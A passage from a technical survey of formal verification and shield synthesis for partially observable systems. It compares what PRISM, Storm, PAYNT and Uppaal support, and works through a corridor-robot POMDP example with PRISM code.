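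In one of their examples, a sensor detects a box on a conveyor belt. The box then passes through three stages, each lasting 8 to 10 seconds, and the controller has one chance to push it off the belt during the last stage. The box enters that stage after 16 to 20 seconds and leaves it after 24 to 30, so a push between 20 and 24 seconds always works. If each stage can last 6 to 10 seconds instead, one box may leave the last stage after 18 seconds while another enters it only after 20, so no strategy with a single push is guaranteed to work.

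There can be many sets of states to explore. A box-sorting problem has only 115 symbolic states when everything is visible, but the prototype explored 10,586 sets of states when the controller's clock was accurate to half a second and 52,615 when it was accurate to a fifth of a second. No strategy exists when the clock is accurate only to a second.

Bulychev, Cassez and colleagues report in *Controllers with Minimal Observation Power* that Tiga implements this algorithm, and they use it to find the cheapest sensors that suffice. For two trains approaching a shared bridge, the best controller needs three of the five available observations. Tiga's current query syntax still allows a list in braces before `control:`, but the documentation doesn't explain this form or give an example.

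Stratego handles partial observation through its learning queries, where `{i, j} -> {d, f}` lists the expressions that the learned strategy may observe. Stratego uses the values of `i` and `j` as they are and divides the ranges of `d` and `f` into intervals. According to Uppaal's documentation, this can greatly reduce learning time, but the learning is not guaranteed to converge to an optimal strategy.

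A strategy learned in this way depends only on the current values of the listed expressions, so it has memory only if the model stores it in a variable. If the original robot, with its noisy scanner and 0.02 risk, observes only the latest report, it can reach the goal with probability at most 0.833. If the model also keeps the lead in a variable and the query lists that variable, Stratego can in principle find the policy that waits for a lead of two and succeeds with probability 0.919.

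The documentation gives no safety guarantee for a strategy that observes only part of the state. Learning under a strategy from the ordinary `control: A[] safe` query does not guarantee safety either, because the actions that strategy permits depend on the full state. In simulation, the permitted actions would reveal to the robot which corridor is open, so it would succeed every time. A real robot has only the reports, so it could not look up the permitted actions. The safe strategy must itself be based on observations, as in the method of Cassez and colleagues.

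### Shields over belief supports

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) builds shields for POMDPs from belief supports. A support is winning if some policy starting from it reaches the goal with probability 1 and enters a bad state with probability 0. The shield permits an action only if every support that could result is winning.

This example uses the version of the robot in which 1% of scans produce a clear image and scans carry no risk. L and R again mean "left blocked" and "right blocked".

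| Support | Permitted | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| {L, R} | scan | enter left, enter right |
| {L} | scan, enter right | enter left |
| {R} | scan, enter left | enter right |

A policy that obeys this shield never crashes, but it could scan forever. To ensure that the policy reaches the goal, Junges and colleagues also require it to be fair, meaning it takes every permitted action infinitely often in any support that keeps recurring. Choosing at random among the permitted actions is enough.

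Junges and colleagues use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula. This avoids listing the supports, which can be exponentially many. The variables encode which actions the policy may take after each observation, which states it can reach, and how many steps separate each state from the goal. The formula requires that no reachable state is bad and that every reachable state has a path to the goal.

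This search finds only memoryless policies, so the method repeats it and builds on earlier solutions. Suppose that after a clear image the robot drives along a hallway that looks the same whichever corridor is blocked:

1. The solver finds a policy that enters the right corridor from the hallway. This policy wins if the clear image has just shown the obstacle on the left.
2. The solver finds the mirror-image policy for an obstacle on the right.
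3. Each policy becomes a new action, a shortcut that leads straight to the goal from states in its winning supports and to a crash from all others. The solver can now find a memoryless policy for the starting support, which scans until it gets a clear image and then takes the matching shortcut.

The shortcuts do not change which supports are winning. According to Junges and colleagues, the method can handle POMDPs with billions of belief supports.

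### Shielded learning and planning

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues) uses these shields to keep agents safe while they learn by trial and error. At each step, the program updates the belief support and removes the actions the shield blocks. The table shows the average number of safety violations over 5,000 episodes on six grid problems, with at most one violation per episode. In the last two settings, the shield was fully active only for the first 1,000 episodes.

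| Setting | During learning | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out | 27 | 5 |

The agents whose shield was gradually removed had mostly learned to behave safely, but only the permanent shield guarantees safety. Shields also helped the agents learn, because fewer episodes ended early in failure. On a grid with traps, an agent choosing at random crashed after about 12 steps, whereas a shielded one reached the goal after about 47. But a shield does not steer the agent towards the goal. In the Evade problem, a random agent with a shield reached the goal only about 8% of the time, compared with about 1% without one.

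*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) adds shields to POMCP, a planner that chooses each action by simulating possible futures. On a refuelling problem with 1,081 states, the unshielded planner entered unsafe states 192 times per run on average. The shielded planners entered none in any test. Computing the winning supports for the whole refuelling model exceeded the one-hour limit, so Sheng and colleagues divided the model into parts and computed the supports for each.

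Dividing the model also made a problem with 1.2 million states manageable. Enforcing safety lowered the average return on that problem from 1,008 to 540, but raised it on the refuelling problem from −199 to 934.

The planner's safety depends on how it represents the belief. POMCP stores a sample of possible states, and the sample may miss an unlikely one. If a state has probability 1/10,000 under the belief, 10,000 independent draws miss it 37% of the time, and the shield then ignores it. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk for the variant that checks actions before planning. The variant that checks them during simulation has the same weakness because it also relies on samples. Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by tracking the belief's exact support.

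In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) also compute shields in parts. On a grid with 101 states, this reduced the synthesis time from 598 seconds to 55. On an Intercept problem with 49,235 states, it took 4,601 seconds, while computing the shield for the whole model timed out. They describe the gain as two orders of magnitude in model size, but among the models whose sizes are listed in their table of synthesis times, the largest solved in parts is at most about five times as large as the largest solved whole.

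Their method also omits a check that Sheng and colleagues make, which counts an exit from one part as a success only if the next part has a winning policy from there. Without it, the robot can arrive in a state where the next shield blocks every action.

### How robust a support-based guarantee is

Because these shields depend only on which transitions are possible, one might conclude that their guarantees are robust by nature. For the robot with clear images, this is true as long as the chance of a clear image is fixed and positive. The shield works equally well at 1% and at 0.01%, although the average wait grows from 100 scans to 10,000. The guarantee becomes weaker if the model is wrong about which transitions exist:

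| Real system compared with the model | Never crashes | Reaches the goal with probability 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same transitions, different fixed probabilities | holds | holds |
| Some modelled transitions never occur | holds | may fail |
| Some transitions are missing from the model | may fail | may fail |

Carr and colleagues proved the positive results in their work on reinforcement learning. (One sentence there gives the condition for extra modelled transitions the wrong way round, but the formal definition is correct.)

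If the probability of a clear image lies in the interval [0, 0.02], that probability may be zero, and the robot may never get a clear image. The robot still never crashes, because extra transitions in the model can only make the tracked support too large. But without a clear image, the shield permits only scanning, so the robot never reaches the goal.

An error missing from the model is more dangerous. Suppose that one clear image in 10,000 shows the wrong corridor as blocked. The tracked support may then exclude the true state, in which case the shield permits the robot to enter the blocked corridor. If the model includes this error, no image ever rules out a state. The support then stays at {L, R}, and the shield forbids both corridors forever because of a 0.0001 risk.

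Positive probabilities are not enough if nature can change them during the run. If the chance of a clear image is 1/4 on the first scan and halves with every later scan, there is a 0.58 probability that the robot never gets one. A positive lower bound, however small, rules this out. The guarantee therefore holds under both static and dynamic uncertainty for interval POMDPs in which every possible transition has such a bound.

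### Thresholds below 1

Support-based shields cannot express the robot's original specification, P≥0.85 [¬crash U goal]. A noisy report never rules out a state, so a shield against crashes blocks both corridors whether the belief is 0.5 or 0.999. The robot then never reaches the goal, whereas the five-node controller guarantees that it gets there without crashing with probability at least 0.864 for accuracies between 0.75 and 0.90.

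A shield that enforces a probability threshold depends on the probabilities, so uncertainty about them matters again. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) assumes that the system's dynamics are known exactly and estimates intervals for its sensor error probabilities from labelled data. The method starts from a shield for visible states. At run time, it tracks every belief that the observations could produce under some probabilities within the intervals. It permits an action only if all of these beliefs give probability at least β to the states where the original shield permits that action.

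For the robot, let β be 0.95 and let the accuracy lie between 0.75 and 0.90. The accuracy may differ from scan to scan, so the worst case for entering the right corridor gives each "left" report the least possible weight and each "right" report the most. A "left" report triples the odds that the left corridor is blocked (0.75/0.25 = 3), and a "right" report divides them by 9 (0.90/0.10 = 9). A belief of 0.95 means odds of 19. Three "left" reports in a row are enough because they give odds of 27, but each "right" report cancels two "left" reports.

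Every policy that obeys this shield satisfies P≤0.05 [F crash] for all scanners within the intervals. However, the shield requires extra scanning. If the accuracy is always 0.75, a robot that enters as soon as the shield permits reaches the goal with probability only about 0.81, below the 0.85 threshold.

*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) shields an agent without needing a precise model of its sensor's errors. In conformal methods, the perception system returns a set of states that contains the true one with a guaranteed probability. Scarbro and Mangal point out that this guarantee can fail when a new policy leads the system to states that differ from those in the data. Their intervals avoid this problem because they bound the sensor's errors separately in each state.

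Scarbro and Mangal's guarantee covers a finite number of steps and holds with the confidence level of the intervals. They use linear programming to enclose the possible beliefs in a simpler, larger set. This computation was feasible for their smaller test models but not for the largest. A variant that samples the beliefs handles larger models but lacks this guarantee.

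## What PRISM, Storm and Uppaal support for each kind of model

Some methods for hidden states can be run with a single query in a released tool, while others exist only as research prototypes. In *Properties, models, and methods*, a post on PRISM's user forum, Goldman (2025) asked for a table showing which properties work with which models. Dave Parker, one of PRISM's developers, replied that the manual explains this for each type of model but that no single table exists.

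The table covers PRISM 4.11 and Storm 1.14.0 (the current versions in autumn 2026), PAYNT and Uppaal. Each cell gives the accepted properties, the kind of answer and the method. A dash means the documentation and release notes list no such analysis.

| Model | PRISM | Storm | PAYNT | Uppaal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDP | PCTL, LTL, expected reward; numerical value, or two-sided bounds on request; value iteration by default | PCTL, LTL, expected reward; numerical value, two-sided bounds or exact fractions; several solvers | reachability; policy as a small decision tree; search over families of policies | safety or reaching a goal whatever happens: exact, symbolic (Tiga); expected time or cost: statistical, learning (Stratego) |
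| Interval MDP | reachability, until, LTL, expected reward; worst-case or best-case value; robust value iteration | reachability, also with a step limit; worst-case or best-case value; robust value iteration | – | – |
| POMDP | reachability, until, expected reward; two-sided bounds and a policy; belief grid | reachability, until, expected reward; two-sided bounds; belief exploration | reachability, expected reward; policy with its value; search over small controllers | expected time or cost; policy with a statistical estimate; learning from listed expressions |
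| Interval POMDP | only for a fixed controller, as an interval Markov chain | builds the model; checks only a fixed controller, as an interval Markov chain | only a finite list of POMDPs, in research versions | – |
| Timed, partly observed | as for POMDPs, plus reachability within a time limit; two-sided bounds; digital clocks, then belief grid | – | – | safety or reaching a goal: strategy or proof that none exists, symbolic (Tiga); expected time or cost: statistical (Stratego) |

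### The corridor robot in PRISM

This is the robot's POMDP in PRISM's language:

```
pomdp

observables phase, report endobservables

module robot
  phase  : [0..4] init 0; // start, choosing, goal, crash, mission over
  side   : [0..1] init 0; // hidden: 0 left blocked, 1 right blocked
  report : [0..2] init 0; // none yet, left, right

  [begin] phase=0 -> 0.5:(phase'=1)&(side'=0) + 0.5:(phase'=1)&(side'=1);
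  [left]  phase=1 -> (phase'=(side=0?3:2))&(side'=0)&(report'=0);
  [right] phase=1 -> (phase'=(side=0?2:3))&(side'=0)&(report'=0);
  [scan]  phase=1 -> 0.833:(report'=side+1) + 0.147:(report'=2-side)
                   + 0.02:(phase'=4)&(side'=0)&(report'=0);
  [done]  phase>=2 -> true;
endmodule

label "goal"  = phase=2;
label "crash" = phase=3;
```

The query is `Pmax=? [ !"crash" U "goal" ]`, and PRISM returns a lower and an upper bound around 0.919.

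The `observables` line omits `side`, which makes the model partially observable. PRISM also accepts expressions as observables, so a model can reveal, for example, whether a battery level is above zero but not the level itself. The observation depends only on the state, so the noisy scanner needs the variable `report`.

PRISM's restrictions on POMDP properties affect how an engineer has to write the model:

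- **Observable targets.** PRISM rejects `Pmax=? [ F side=1 ]`, because states that look the same differ in `side`.
- **A single starting state.** For an MDP, PRISM can compute a value for every state. For a POMDP it computes one only for a single state, so a model that starts with an uncertain belief needs an opening step like `begin`.
- **No step limits.** PRISM lists no query such as F≤10 goal for POMDPs. The engineer can add an observable counter to the model and ask for the goal to be reached before the counter runs out.
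- **No LTL.** PRISM accepts G F dock for an MDP or an interval MDP but not for a POMDP. For F (a ∧ F b), the engineer can add the automaton's state as another observable variable. That works only if the policy can observe a and b.

### Clocks that the policy can see

PRISM also accepts partially observable probabilistic timed automata (POPTAs), which add clocks to a POMDP. It uses the "digital clocks" method to translate them into POMDPs. This method lets time advance only in whole units, so each clock becomes an integer variable. It rules out strict comparisons, such as x < 3, and comparisons between two clocks. All clocks must also be observable.

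Suppose each of the robot's scans takes exactly 2 seconds and entering a corridor takes no time. The query `Pmax=? [ F<=T "goal" ]` then returns the maximum probability of reaching the goal within T seconds. This probability is 0.833 for 4 seconds, 0.898 for 6 or 8 seconds, and 0.914 for 10 seconds, compared with 0.919 without a deadline. The robot therefore needs at least 6 seconds to meet the 0.85 threshold. A fourth scan does not raise the probability because it can leave the reports tied, with no time to break the tie.

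In a POPTA, the strategy chooses when things happen as well as which action to take, so PRISM lets it choose uncertain durations too. If a scan is modelled as lasting 2 to 3 seconds, PRISM computes the maximum probability with 2-second scans and returns 0.898 for a 6-second deadline. If scans actually take 3 seconds, only two fit before the deadline, and the robot achieves at most 0.833. A modeller who wants a guarantee should set the duration to 3 seconds, and the robot then needs 9 seconds to reach 0.898. Uppaal Tiga avoids this problem because it lets the environment choose the duration.

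POPTAs also cannot model hidden timing. In the conveyor-belt example of Cassez and colleagues, the controller cannot see when the box moves from one stage to the next, so the clock that measures a stage would have to be unobservable.

### Intervals or hidden states, but not both

To allow for a scanner accuracy between 0.75 and 0.90, an engineer would replace the probabilities of the `scan` command with intervals:

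`[0.735,0.882]:(report'=side+1) + [0.098,0.245]:(report'=2-side) + …`

PRISM lists interval Markov chains and interval MDPs as its supported uncertain models, but not interval POMDPs. If the engineer deletes the `observables` line and changes `pomdp` to `mdp`, PRISM can analyse the model, but `Pmaxmin` returns 1 because the policy can now see the obstacle.

PRISM added support for POMDPs and POPTAs in version 4.7 (2021) and for interval models in version 4.8 (2023), which also extended strategy generation to POMDPs. In the 2023 tool comparison, *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, PRISM was the only participant in the category for robust decisions under uncertainty, and that category included no experiments. The highlighted changes in PRISM 4.11 (October 2026) concern rewards, MDP solvers and file formats.

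Storm has come closer, but no announcement up to version 1.14.0, released in August 2026, mentions an analysis that searches for a policy in an interval POMDP. Version 1.9.0 introduced interval models and robust value iteration (Storm, 2024), and version 1.10.0 added support for building interval POMDPs through the Python interface (Storm, 2025). Version 1.12.0 added verification of interval Markov chains, which is needed to verify a fixed controller (Storm, 2026), and version 1.13.0 added bounded model checking of interval MDPs.

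Storm also supports ordinary POMDPs less directly than MDPs. Volk and colleagues explain that its Python interface has no regular model-checking call for POMDPs, since the problem is undecidable and the available algorithms serve different goals. The user instead sets up a belief exploration, which has its own options, and receives a lower and an upper bound.

### What mathematics rules out

Undecidability explains why PRISM and Storm return two bounds for a POMDP, but it does not explain all the gaps in the table.

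When the labels are observable, PRISM could handle formulas such as F (a ∧ F b) on a POMDP by building the product automatically, as it already does for an MDP. Users currently have to build it themselves. G F dock is harder because the end components of the visible-state model give only an upper bound.

The missing analysis of interval POMDPs is also partly a software problem, since an engineer can already get two-sided bounds on the robust value by combining existing functions:

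1. Pick one POMDP from the uncertainty set and compute an upper bound for it. Since nature could always choose this POMDP, the bound also holds for the robust value.
2. Take the policy that the tool found, combine it with the interval model and compute the worst case of the resulting interval chain. This gives a lower bound.

For the robot, picking an accuracy of 0.75 makes both bounds 0.864. In other models, there may be no single member of the set bad enough to make the bounds meet, however long the tool runs. A built-in method could search automatically for a member that brings the bounds closer, as Galesloot and colleagues do in their training loop.

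Scaling would remain a problem even with complete software. Digital clocks multiply the number of states by the number of clock values before PRISM builds its belief grid, and a controller search over an interval model has to repeat the worst-case check for many candidates.

### File formats

Until recently, passing a model from one tool to another was awkward. PRISM's `.tra` files contain only transitions, so rewards need separate files and the reader has to guess the type of model. Storm's `.drn` files contain more information but are verbose, and both formats are slow for large models.

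*UMB* (Andriushchenko, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2026) presents a common binary format for models. A UMB file is an archive with an index and a set of binary arrays. It describes a model by its states, the choices available in each state and the branches of each choice, and attaches further data to these. For the robot's POMDP, which has 10 states, 22 choices and 35 branches, the file attaches a probability to each branch and one of seven observations to each state. For an interval version of this POMDP, it stores two numbers per branch instead of one.

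PRISM has supported the format since version 4.10, released in January 2026. Andriushchenko and colleagues date Storm's support to version 1.12, but Storm (2026) announced it for 1.13.0 and reports full compliance only from 1.14.0. PAYNT and Stormvogel can read and write the files through Storm. PRISM and Storm can therefore store an interval POMDP that neither can solve. Andriushchenko and colleagues say this helps researchers, who can now test a new algorithm without first writing a modelling language and a parser.

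Exchanging models between tools already helps with other models. Storm built and minimised a model of a Bitcoin attack in under three seconds and saved it as a UMB file. The model checker mcsta then checked a time-bounded property in 13 seconds, whereas Storm's own method had produced no result after two minutes.

The format does not yet store formulas, so it cannot represent clock conditions or probabilities that depend on a shared unknown. A file can specify that the scanner's accuracy lies in an interval, but not that it is the same in every state. In the example of the technician who may have swapped the wires, keeping the unknown the same across states raises the guarantee from 0.5 to close to 0.919. The format also leaves policies and specifications for a later version.

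### Benchmarks

The 2023 comparison used three benchmark instances for POMDPs, 66 for multi-objective analysis and 229 for state-space exploration. An instance is a model with fixed parameters and one property, so three instances cover very little. Research papers contain more POMDPs, but no shared collection of them has the standing of the Quantitative Verification Benchmark Set, which supplied 100 instances for the first comparison in 2019. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the speed of UMB on 36 models from that set, all Markov chains or MDPs.

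Without a common set of benchmarks, results from different papers are hard to compare. For example, Hudák and colleagues could not compare Lexpop with RFPG on the power-management problem, where RFPG had its clearest success. The 2023 report also notes that most papers on advanced problems evaluate a research prototype that never becomes a maintained tool.

### Bounds that cross

In *Step Four*, the online version of Storm's Orchard tutorial, Storm prints a lower bound of 0.6313573 for the POMDP with hidden trees, which is above the upper bound of 0.6313567, along with a warning. The tutorial attributes the discrepancy to the default precision of 10⁻⁶. The error is harmless for Orchard, but it shows that the bounds come from numerical iteration and are not certified. A user with a threshold within 10⁻⁶ of the answer could not rely on them.

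For MDPs too, PRISM uses value iteration by default, with an unsound stopping rule based on a relative threshold of 10⁻⁶. PRISM's *Solution methods and options* also documents interval iteration, but only for the explicit engine, which lists every state instead of using decision diagrams. PRISM reports an error after 10,000 iterations unless the user raises the limit. The consensus protocol for which Forejt and colleagues needed 70,681 iterations would exceed that limit.

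An independent check is easiest for a finished policy. Since version 4.11, PRISM can export a strategy as the full model it induces, including in UMB format. Storm can then load this Markov chain and recompute the probability of success, with exact fractions if the chain is small enough. The check would catch an error in PRISM's solver, but not a mistake in the engineer's model.
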